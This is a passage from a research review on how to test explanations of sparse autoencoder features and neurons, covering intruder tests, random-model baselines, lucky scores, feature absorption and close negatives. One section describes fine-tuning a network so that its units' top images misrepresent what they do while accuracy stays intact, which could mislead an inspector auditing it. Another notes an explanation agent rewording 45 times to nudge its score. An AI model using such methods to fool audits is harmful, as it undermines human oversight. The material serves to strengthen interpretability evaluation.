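Accuracy was up to 20% lower in the weaker deciles but stayed well above chance, and the most interpretable features stayed above 75% even in those deciles. This is good evidence that weak activations are not just noise, at least for many features in these SAEs. However, the marks around tokens may have made the test easier. In passages that activate the feature, the marks are on the tokens where it fires, but in the intruder they are on random tokens, which can look out of place by themselves.

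Passages in a weak decile may share a meaning that still differs from that of the top decile. To check this, Paulo and Belrose replaced the intruder with a passage that activates the same feature at a different strength, and gave the test to Llama 3.1 70B. If a feature were either on or off for a single concept, passages from all deciles would look alike, and accuracy would stay near chance, which is 20%. When four passages came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest, Llama picked out the intruder 51% of the time, which suggests that the weakest passages often look different from the strongest.

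In the reverse test, with four weak passages and a strong intruder, Llama was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A feature that measures the degree of something, such as how angry a text is, should produce roughly equal accuracy in both directions. The difference may arise because the strong passages are all alike and the weak ones vary. A weak passage would then stand out among four strong ones, but in the reverse test the strong passage would look typical, and Llama would pick one of the odder weak passages instead.

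A second method in the same paper compares passages with a small embedding model. It could hardly tell the deciles apart, except for the highest, where it scored between 0.64 and 0.70 (0.5 is chance). Paulo and Belrose suspect that the surrounding text is similar across deciles and that the difference is mostly in the marked token, which the embedding model largely ignores. The exception suggests that the top-activating examples people usually read are also the least typical in subject matter.

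### Features that become broader

Kerrigan and colleagues trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. One feature's strongest activations are on words for nuclear weapons, in sentences about building bombs or about equipment that could trigger them. At activations between 1.58 and 2.02, the same feature fires on "troops", "threat" and "operation", in passages about international conflict in general. These weaker examples have a broader meaning but are still related to the strong ones.

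Their second example is less tidy, because some weak activations share the subject of the strong ones while others share only a word. At its highest activations, the feature fires on mentions of the Space Shuttle. At activations between 1.94 and 2.82, it fires on space probes and SpaceShipOne, but also on "shuttled" in a story about a person being moved around, and on "Enterprise" in "USS Enterprise". Enterprise was also the name of a space shuttle.

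Kerrigan and colleagues say that features commonly have a clear focus in their top activations and a less clear one in lower ones, but they show only these two cases and give no count. Their SAE may also exaggerate the pattern. It keeps exactly eight features active on every token, so when fewer than eight clearly match, it also activates features that fit poorly, which may account for some of the weak activations. An SAE with more features might also have separate features for nuclear weapons and for conflict.

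These cases and the intruder tests show that many weak firings have a recognisable meaning, but that an explanation based on the top examples often doesn't describe them. It is therefore wrong to dismiss all weak firings as noise, though a single sentence that covers the whole range may be too vague to use. A label would be more useful if it included the range for which it holds. For example, "Arabic script, above an activation of 5" is right 98% of the time, and anyone building a monitor on the feature would know where to set the threshold.

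### More than one description

Standard prompts make such labels unlikely. Paulo and colleagues tell their explainer, "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." Puri and colleagues tell theirs to treat all the sentences as one corpus and return a single concept in very few words, or report that there is none. An explainer given examples of both nuclear weapons and troop movements has to leave something out or choose a vaguer phrase that covers both.

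Two methods allow several descriptions per feature. For image networks, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco proposed Clustered Compositional Explanations in 2023. Their method groups a neuron's activations into bands by value. For each band, it searches for the logical combination of labelled concepts, such as "bed or sofa", that best matches the image regions with activations in that band. For language models, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues introduced PRISM in 2025. It turns highly activating passages into vectors, clusters them by similarity, and has a language model describe each cluster separately.

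Dividing examples into activation bands suits the nuclear weapons feature, whose meaning changes with its activation. Clustering is better for a polysemantic feature that fires equally strongly on two unrelated concepts, because every band would contain both. If PRISM's passages all come from the top of the range, though, it will find several meanings there but miss any that appear only at weaker activations.

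Bands can also miss a rare concept, depending on where the boundaries are. Suppose we divide the firings in the constructed example into five bands with k-means, a standard method that makes the values within each group as close together as possible. The As are so numerous that k-means uses all five bands to divide them more finely. The Bs end up in the top band, where As outnumber them by about 100 to 1, so the description of that band would be "A". Five bands of equal width would put most of the Bs in a band with hardly any As.

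Clustering has the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where almost any small group of neighbouring sentences shares a theme. A method that always divides the passages into five clusters will produce five plausible descriptions, even for a feature with a single meaning. For example, a feature that responds to quotation marks could get separate descriptions for songs, novels and interviews. Each would accurately describe the passages in its cluster, but none would identify quotation marks as what the feature responds to.

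Adding descriptions also makes it easier to raise recall while lowering precision. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 passages. One description fits 60 of these and 100 non-activating passages, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 37.5%. If five descriptions together fit 95 of the activating passages and 500 non-activating ones, recall rises to 95% but precision falls to 16%. Testing on non-activating passages is therefore at least as important for a list of descriptions as for a single one.

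### Adding examples where the feature is silent

The explainer can also use such passages, but none of the five sampling schemes is meant to supply them. With them, it could, for instance, rule out "animal" as too broad for the neuron that fires only on pets.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested how useful low-activation examples are for SAE features of two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They took 1,000 features for each combination of encoder and image collection. GPT-5.6 Terra saw example images for a feature and then had to say which of two new images activates it more. The new images were similar overall but differed strongly in activation, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one version, the examples were only the images with the highest activations. In another, they also included images with the lowest.

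| Image collection | DINOv3, top only | DINOv3, top and lowest | SigLIP 2, top only | SigLIP 2, top and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds (birds) | 66.3% | 73.0% | 61.0% | 67.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 64.3% | 70.3% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Cars | 67.4% | 73.2% | 65.5% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet | 74.7% | 76.9% | 71.8% | 73.5% |

Adding the lowest-activation images helped in all eight cases, by an average of 5 percentage points. The gains were largest for birds, where the images have so much in common that many explanations fit the top examples. They were smallest for ImageNet, whose classes are easier to tell apart. Some of the gain may come from giving the model more images, since Gu and colleagues didn't try adding more top images instead.

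These figures are for a model that sees the example images directly, while most pipelines summarize the examples in a sentence. In a smaller test with 200 features from NABirds, Gu and colleagues had the model write a description first and then predict from the description alone. Accuracy was 62.9% with descriptions based on top-activating images and 67.3% when the lowest-activating ones were included, so most of the benefit remained when the model used only a written description.

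The test provides little evidence about weak activations, because the more active image in each pair always came from the top 15% of the activation range and the other activated the feature less than 15% as strongly. A description could do well by separating strong activations from very weak or absent ones. Testing whether low-activation examples also help with the middle of the range would require pairs in which both images activate the feature moderately.

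## Would a meaningless direction also produce coherent examples?

A direction that the network never uses can still have top-activating examples that clearly share a concept, so a coherent list doesn't show that the network has learned that concept. To judge how much evidence a coherent list or a high score provides, we need to know how often meaningless directions do equally well.

In BERT, annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions about as often as in those for neurons, probably because similar sentences have similar internal states. In any network, the activations of two inputs with states x and y along a direction w differ by at most |w| × |x − y|, so similar states have similar activations even along a random direction. Suppose the word "trainers" occurs 500 times in a corpus and the model's state is nearly the same each time. If one occurrence has a very high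 activation, so do the other 499, and they can fill the whole top-20 list.

### Language models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on untrained versions of the same models. For one version, they redrew every weight from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the trained weight matrix. For another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. For a third, they used the weights that Pythia's developers saved before the first training step. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random noise every time the token appeared.

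They trained every SAE in the usual way, on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, then explained and scored 100 random features from each. The main score, a version of fuzzing, was the chance that the scorer rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored worse relative to the trained ones.

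The random models scored well without any training, while the control scored near chance despite having trained weights. The scores therefore seem to depend much more on whether each word has a consistent vector than on what the model has learned. The quality of the SAE also made little difference to the scores. For Pythia-1B, an SAE with a very small dictionary was clearly worse at rebuilding the model's states, but its explanations scored about as well.

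Heap and colleagues print nine sample features from the random models. In all nine, the top three examples are coherent only because they activate on the same token. One feature fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", presumably because it was also given examples with other words.

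To measure how far features depend on single tokens, they calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is a token's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. H is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, and about 2.1 if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features there are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they fire on many different words and still have an explanation that fits. Since the measure uses only top examples, however, it would miss a feature that fires strongly on one word and weakly on many others.

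Random networks may produce explainable features because they preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are concept vectors and z is zero for most concepts. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The concept vectors have changed, but the same few concepts are active, so an SAE may still be able to recover them. Random networks may also create sparse structure. In a small experiment, passing data through a random two-layer network made the data easier to reconstruct from a few features, whether the data were word vectors or Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

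### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, took the opposite approach and kept the trained language model but randomised part of the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines, which constrain either the encoder (the part that determines when each feature fires) or the decoder (the part that rebuilds the model's state):

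- a fixed decoder, whose vectors stay at their random starting values
- a nearly fixed decoder, whose vectors can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values
- a fixed encoder, whose directions stay random while training sets only the firing thresholds and the decoder

GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation for each of 200 features after seeing up to 15 of the feature's top-activating passages. Each explanation was then tested on 50 passages that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 random passages that didn't activate it. In Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with the nearly fixed decoder. With the fixed encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

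The other tests measured how much of the variation in the model's states the SAE reproduces, how well the single best feature identifies a concept, and whether researchers can edit one fact without changing others:

| SAE | Variation reproduced | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Nearly fixed decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
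| Fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but their headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on the last two tests. The explanation scores come from a single run, without significance tests.

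The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction learned in training. Gemma-2-2B's states have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The encoder can learn too, and it alone determines which examples activate a feature most, so it is unsurprising that the examples are coherent. The baseline does show that good explanations are little evidence about the decoder vectors, which researchers use to steer models.

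The fixed encoder is the closest test of whether meaningless directions produce coherent examples, because training does not choose its directions. About 60 of its 200 features scored above 0.7. Luck can't explain that, since an explanation unrelated to its feature would get more than 70 of 100 passages right at most about once in 60,000 tries. Some random directions in a trained model therefore do respond to recognisable kinds of text.

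The results for images were less clear. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and untrained SAEs on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, using images from four levels of each feature's activation range. In layers 3 and 9, some trained features had clearer concepts than the untrained ones. In layers 5 and 7, many trained features were ambiguous too.

### Why the results seem to disagree

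Another random baseline, an SAE with random weights and no training, did much worse. Paulo and colleagues found that its features had median scores of 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, barely above those for random explanations. The interquartile ranges of the scores for the random and trained SAEs don't overlap.

| Random part | Trained parts | Explanation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SAE | Similar to those for a trained language model |
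| Most of the decoder | Language model, encoder, rest of the decoder | 0.88, compared with 0.90 |
| Encoder directions | Language model, thresholds, decoder | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Whole SAE | Language model | 0.55 and 0.54, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 |

The scores are high in the first two rows, where the encoder's directions were learned from the data, and lower in the last two, where they are random. This difference explains most of the apparent conflict. Explanation scores can be used to tell a trained encoder from a random one, but they are a poor way to tell a trained language model from a random one.

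The studies also used different models, scorers and test passages, so a 0.88 in one can't be compared directly with a 0.76 in another. The choice of test passages matters especially for random directions, which may be coherent only at the top. In Paulo and colleagues' test, only ten of the 100 activating passages come from the strongest tenth of the range, and there are 100 non-activating ones. Suppose an explanation fits every passage in the strongest tenth, but fits only a share f of all other passages, whether or not they activate the feature. Its accuracy is then

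(10 + 90f + 100(1 − f)) / 200 = 0.55 − 0.05f.

When f is small, this is almost exactly the random SAE's score, so its top-activating examples could have been perfectly coherent. In that case, the same explanation would have scored nearly 1 if all 100 activating passages had come from the strongest tenth. The published medians don't show whether the top examples were coherent, but scores for each tenth of the range would.

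### Replies from supporters of SAEs

Interpretability researchers debated Heap and colleagues' result. One participant in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online forum discussion, points out that single-token features are the easiest to explain, because the scorer only has to look for one token. The participant also describes a feature that tracks position and asserts that an SAE on a random model would never contain one. Another participant quotes a prediction that features from random networks are much worse, and that the similar scores reflect problems with the evaluation methods.

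Bricken and colleagues had already found some evidence for this when they trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find a sensible explanation for them. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because rare words often correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

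The critics accept much of this. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". But if an explanation like "fires on the word Stark" can score well in a random model, a high score is still poor evidence that training produced the feature, even when the explanation is true.

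Changing a feature is a better test of whether a model uses it. Paulo and colleagues increased one feature at a time while Gemma 2 9B wrote text, then measured how much the resulting text raised the probability a second model assigned to the feature's explanation. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than random ones, especially when the change was strong. The fact-editing test in the previous table distinguishes the two less well, perhaps because it changes many features at once. A large set of individually meaningless features may be enough to produce the right edit.

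Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE also train the three random baselines on the same data, repeat the comparison with several random seeds, and report the gap for each test separately. Comparing with baselines would also help when judging individual explanations, because a score of 0.85 is impressive if 1% of baseline features reach it but not if 40% do.

### Lucky explanations

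The forum discussion compares the SAE results to a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity. They had tested thousands of small regions, and some looked active by chance. Similarly, when researchers score many features and then look at the best ones, some of those can have scored well by chance.

Suppose 100,000 features all have meaningless explanations. We test each explanation on 20 independent passages, each equally likely to activate the feature or not. The scorer is then right half the time, and the chance that it gets at least 16 right is

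[C(20,16) + C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)] / 2^20 = 6,196 / 1,048,576 = 0.59%.

About 590 explanations would therefore score 80% or more by chance, and about two would get at least 19 right. With 50 passages per feature, only about one explanation would reach 80%. With 100, practically none would, although the highest-scoring one would still get about 71 right.

The number of lucky explanations also depends on the design of the test. If every test contains ten activating and ten non-activating passages, and the scorer accepts only one passage in ten, a meaningless explanation will nearly always score close to 50%. Only about five of the 100,000 would score at least 16 out of 20.

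In practice, some explanations are good. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 are right on 80% of passages and the other 99,000 are meaningless. In the original test, about 630 good explanations and 585 meaningless ones would score at least 16 out of 20, so nearly half of the selected explanations would be meaningless.

The remedy is to rescore the selected features on fresh examples and report only the new scores. With 100 new passages per feature and a threshold of 70, almost all of the 630 good explanations would pass, and almost certainly none of the 585 meaningless ones. This requires about 6% as many judgments as the first round. The average score of the good explanations would also fall from 86% to the true 80%, because the first round selected explanations that scored well partly by chance. The new passages should come from different documents, since copies of the old passages would reproduce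 the same chance results.

Some pipelines write several explanations for each feature and keep the best, which adds another round of selection. With ten meaningless candidates per feature and independent errors, 5.8% of features would have at least one that scores 16 or more. Korznikov and colleagues' concept test also involves selection, since it uses the best of 73,728 features. They point out that in such a large dictionary, some features will match a concept by chance.

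Rescoring explanations on fresh examples shows which scores were lucky, but not which patterns would exist without training. The "Stark" feature could score well on every new sample, and only a random baseline would show that this doesn't require a trained model. Both checks are necessary, because the baseline can't identify which individual scores were lucky. Rescoring is worthwhile even for good explanations, because rankings of real features can be unstable.

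### Changing a unit's top images on purpose

A list of top images can also be misleading because somebody has altered the network. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues showed that further training can change which images activate a unit most strongly while keeping the network's outputs nearly the same (*Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, 2023). They worked mainly with AlexNet, an early image classifier. For one unit, the training replaced all the top images with pictures of other things and lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.04%.

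That figure proves little by itself, because removing the unit entirely lowered accuracy by only 0.2%. Accuracy barely depends on any single unit, so a unit's behavior can change a lot without affecting it much. Changing the top images of every unit in a layer is a stronger test, because the network can't work without the whole layer. Accuracy still fell by less than half a percent. The top images also changed in a validation set that wasn't used to make the alteration, so a fresh sample would not have restored the original interpretation.

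In another experiment, Nanfack and colleagues made goldfish appear among the top images of many unrelated units. Much of each unit's overall ranking of images stayed the same. Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, averaged 0.65, so about 83% of pairs kept their order. Someone who looked only at the top ten images might call such a unit a goldfish detector, but a sample from the whole activation range would probably look much more like one from the original unit.

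The experiment shows that a network can perform normally while its top images misrepresent what its units do, though it does not show that ordinary training causes this. The possibility matters most when the people who supply a network have an interest in how others interpret it, for instance because an inspector is checking it for bias.

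## Does the feature fire wherever its explanation applies?

An explanation's precision is the share of inputs fitting it that activate the feature, so it depends on how many fitting inputs don't activate the feature. A set of activating examples never includes those inputs, whether it contains the top 20 firings, a sample from each tenth of the activation range, or every firing in the corpus. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 passages that mention a day of the week. The explanation "days of the week" has 100% precision if these are the only such passages in the corpus and 1% if there are 99,000 more, but the activating examples are the same in both cases.

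Adding a few random passages to the test rarely reveals that an explanation is too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common, the explanation's precision is 0.5. If "2001" occurs in 0.1% of excerpts, the five random excerpts in the original scoring test have only a 1 − 0.999^5, or 0.5%, chance of including it, so the explanation could get a perfect score in nearly every test. A researcher would need about 3,000 random excerpts for a 95% chance of including "2001", so it is more practical to search for inputs that fit the explanation, or to write them.

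### Errors in GPT-4's explanations

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the explanations of 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fit the explanation.

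Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. Even for these high-scoring explanations, more than a third of the inputs that fit the explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the inputs that activated it did not fit the explanation. The original scores did not predict which of the 300 explanations were better (the correlation was −0.1), but they only ranged from 0.8 to 1, which could hide a real relationship.

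Many of the cases where a neuron failed to fire look arbitrary. The neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in another sentence. A neuron for four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and one for reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". But the explanation for the "most" neuron may have merged two uses of the word, since the neuron fired in "most people" but not in "the most talented artist".

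Precision also depends on how one reads the explanation. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, so a neuron that doesn't fire on question marks could count as a success or a failure. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which leaves the boundary just as unclear. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their tests, so the errors they count are mostly clear ones.

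They also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. For neurons that supposedly represent years, they gave the model "The year after 2023 is" and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, replacing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations changed the answer about as often as replacing random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so some neurons did carry the information, but the explanations were a poor way to find them.

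### New text that resembles the examples

When a feature doesn't fire on an input that fits its explanation, either the explanation is too broad or the feature has a gap. For example, the explanation "belt" was too broad for the feature that fires on "under someone's belt". A feature that fires on most mentions of watermelon but misses some for no visible reason has a gap, which rewording the explanation would not fix.

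Tian and colleagues separate the feature's behavior from the quality of its explanation by leaving the explanation out. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples with the activating tokens marked, and ask for ten new texts that share what the examples have in common and vary only in the ways the examples vary. The feature's score is the share of these texts on which it fires. This is the precision that a perfect description of the examples would have. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

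In an SAE with a million features on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had explanations that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test. Most of these features fired on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (6%) did not, including 23 (2%) that fired on no more than a fifth.

Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, since ten texts are a small sample. If all 1,347 features had a precision of 0.8, about 44 would still fire on five texts or fewer. Chance can't explain the 23, because we would expect fewer than one feature to do that badly. However, the language model wrote all ten texts in a single request, so one mistake about the pattern could have affected all of them.

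To check for such mistakes, annotators compared new texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where the texts came from. Of the 62 generated texts that failed to activate the feature, they judged 79% indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. Of the 24 texts that did activate it, they judged 83% indistinguishable. With samples this small, the true gap between the two rates could be as large as 20 percentage points, but most of the failures weren't caused by text on the wrong subject.

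Precision falls as SAEs get wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, and it also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven different types.

These averages exclude features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. In 112 smaller SAEs, this filter raised the average from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the excluded features may need more context, but others may have gaps in where they fire. The filter also removes more features from wider SAEs, so the true decline with width could be steeper.

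### Feature absorption

One reason a feature may not fire everywhere its explanation applies is that the SAE is trained to use few features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe this effect, which they call feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption*. A feature that seems to track a simple concept, such as "starts with S", doesn't fire on particular words, such as "short", because a more specific feature for that word fires instead.

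The arithmetic is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a vector s and the word "short" by a vector t, both of length 1 and at right angles. Its state is s on most words that start with S, and s + t on "short". The SAE must rebuild these states, and its training penalty is the sum of the activations. It can do this in two ways:

| | "Starts with S" feature, on "sand" | "Starts with S" feature, on "short" | "Short" feature, on "short" | Total activation on "short" |
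|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With separate features, the SAE rebuilds "short" by adding s and t. With absorption, the "short" feature's decoder vector points along s + t, so that feature can rebuild the whole state alone with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), since the decoder vector has length 1. The "starts with S" feature then has to switch off on "short", or the SAE would add s twice. Its encoder can learn the direction s − t, which gives 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short".

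Both solutions rebuild the model's state perfectly, but absorption has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The SAE still encodes the fact that "short" starts with S, but as part of the "short" feature. A reader who looks at the "starts with S" feature sees "sand", "silver" and "seven", and has no reason to suspect that "short" is missing. Sampling weaker activations wouldn't help, because the activation on "short" is zero.

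Chanin and colleagues studied spelling because the first letter of every word is known, which let them count errors exactly. They found the features that best identify each letter, then looked for words on which those features did not fire and another feature supplied the letter's direction instead. For example, a feature for "starts with E" did not fire on "Elephant". Across more than 200 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, this failure, called absorption, was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token.

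Tian and colleagues' results fit this pattern. At a given width, precision was higher in SAEs with more active features. Precision also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to reduce the problems of scaling. But they did not determine how many of the gaps were due to absorption, so its extent beyond spelling is still uncertain. Spelling may especially favour absorption, because every occurrence of "short" starts with S. When two concepts overlap only some of the time, merging them does less to reduce the number of active features.

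### Gaps near the cutoff

In SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, a feature just above the cutoff can also become inactive because others narrowly outrank it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and measured how often the features active on the original were still active on the paraphrase.

On GPT-2, they trained SAEs with three widths and three limits on the number of active features. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 reduced the share of rarer features that stayed active after paraphrasing from 0.645 to 0.497, while width made almost no difference. These rarer features were active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, still far more often than the "to be" feature. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. For example, one feature ranked last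 of the 128 kept, and a paraphrase moved it to 155th.

This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that precision was higher when more features were active. The difference may come from the inputs. Their new texts mostly imitate top-activating examples, on which the feature's activation is far above any cutoff. The paraphrase test counts every active feature, however weak, and a higher limit on the number of active features lets in more weak ones. A feature could therefore fire reliably on text like its top examples but unreliably on milder cases.

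The paraphrase test has two weaknesses. It averages the model's states over all the tokens in a text, although the SAEs were trained on single tokens. A paraphrase may also remove exactly what a feature responds to, so a feature for the word "purchase" should not fire when the new text says "buy". Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. They also trained SAEs to keep a text's active features above the cutoff on its paraphrases. This raised survival from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts for GPT-2, but a similar test on Gemma-2-9B showed no improvement.

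### Close negatives

Close negatives are inputs that resemble a feature's activating examples but do not activate it. They are a much harder test of an explanation than random passages. For the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the bus stop passage is a close negative.

Researchers can find close negatives by comparing features or by comparing texts. EleutherAI looks for features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions, then takes passages where a neighbouring feature fires but the original feature does not. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) instead selects sentences by their similarity. It reports that existing explanations tend to be too broad and that close negatives are better at proving them wrong. It also improves explanations by splitting them into structured components and refining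 them repeatedly through a branching search.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores for both random and close negatives. For each of eight models, one language model explained 100 randomly chosen SAE features and another scored the explanations by detection. The close negatives came from features with similar decoder vectors. The score is the chance that the scorer ranks an activating passage above a non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5.

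| Model | Qwen explains: random | Qwen explains: close | Mistral explains: random | Mistral explains: close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
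| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

Close negatives lowered scores in all 16 comparisons, removing on average 39% of the advantage over guessing when Qwen wrote the explanations and 30% when Mistral did. With random negatives, features of Gemma-2-9B seem clearly easier to explain than those of GPT-2, but with close negatives the two are practically equal. The explanations for Gemma-2-9B may identify the right general subject more often without being any better at distinguishing close negatives from text where the feature fires.

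A low score on close negatives could still be the fault of either the explanation or the feature. In the absorption example, the decoder vectors for "starts with S" and "short" have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so passages containing "short" would be natural close negatives for the "starts with S" feature. A scorer given the explanation "words starting with S" will correctly say that "short" fits, and the test will count this as an error. Close negatives also make up a much larger share of the test than they would of ordinary text, so the score doesn't directly measure accuracy on ordinary text.

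### Agents that write their own tests

A language model can write difficult test cases, which avoids having to search a corpus for them. Texts written from an explanation can quickly show that it is wrong. In one example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's explanation of a feature was about web development instructions, but texts written to fit it didn't activate the feature at all. Texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature was explained as "third-person singular verbs" but fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. These are selected examples, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

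An agent can go further by using each result to design the next test. *SAGE* (2025) keeps several possible explanations for a feature and revises them over many rounds of testing. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to features that supposedly represent reasoning. It inserts particular tokens into other text and has a language model write counterexamples, to test whether the features respond to reasoning or only to words that often accompany it.

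Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that writes four kinds of input:

- texts that should activate the feature
- texts that should not
- pairs that differ only in the supposed cause
- unusual cases designed to break the current explanation

One feature did not activate on sentences about music videos, so the agent concluded that the feature responds to recorded evidence and not to the word "video".

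Overall, the agent's explanations averaged 81.6% across three standard tests on 27 features of Gemma-2-2B, below the 83.8% for EleutherAI's ordinary pipeline but above the 67.6% for explanations by human experts. One expert wrote that a feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That explanation scored 59% on detection, while the pipeline's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

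Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the scorer has trouble applying careful, qualified explanations. That is plausible, but the experts may also have been wrong about some features. Scoring all three sets of explanations on close negatives would help settle this, since careful boundaries should matter most there. The agent also had little reason to use its own tests, because it was trying to raise the standard scores. On one feature, it made 45 attempts to reword its explanation to gain 2 percentage points.

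Their manual review of 50 explanations from the ordinary pipeline gives a clearer reason for using agents. They judged 19 inadequate, including seven that were too broad or too narrow and seven that described inputs when the feature was better understood by its effect on the model's output. But they overstate the problem when they write that Tian and colleagues found poor sensitivity in most interpretable features. Tian and colleagues found it in about 6%. The agent was also expensive, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, about 2,000 to 8,500 times Paulo and colleagues' estimate for a single explanation.

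### Is generated text a fair test?

All these tests assume that the sentences a language model writes are similar enough to the text the feature normally operates on. If they aren't, the feature may fail to fire because the input is unusual, even though its explanation is right for ordinary text.

Some generated texts may fail to activate a feature because they include too little context. In about 30% of Tian and colleagues' generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the one that should have activated the feature, and these texts failed more often. Real examples had up to ten tokens of context. Eight features with high explanation scores never fired on any generated text. For three of them, this was probably because the texts began with the target words.

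However, the generated texts can't usually be too strange, because most features fire on most of them, with averages of 0.85 to 0.94. The objection is therefore strongest for individual features with low scores. The features also didn't fire merely because the texts copied the examples. A generated text shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example in 3.1% of pairs, slightly less often than two real examples did.

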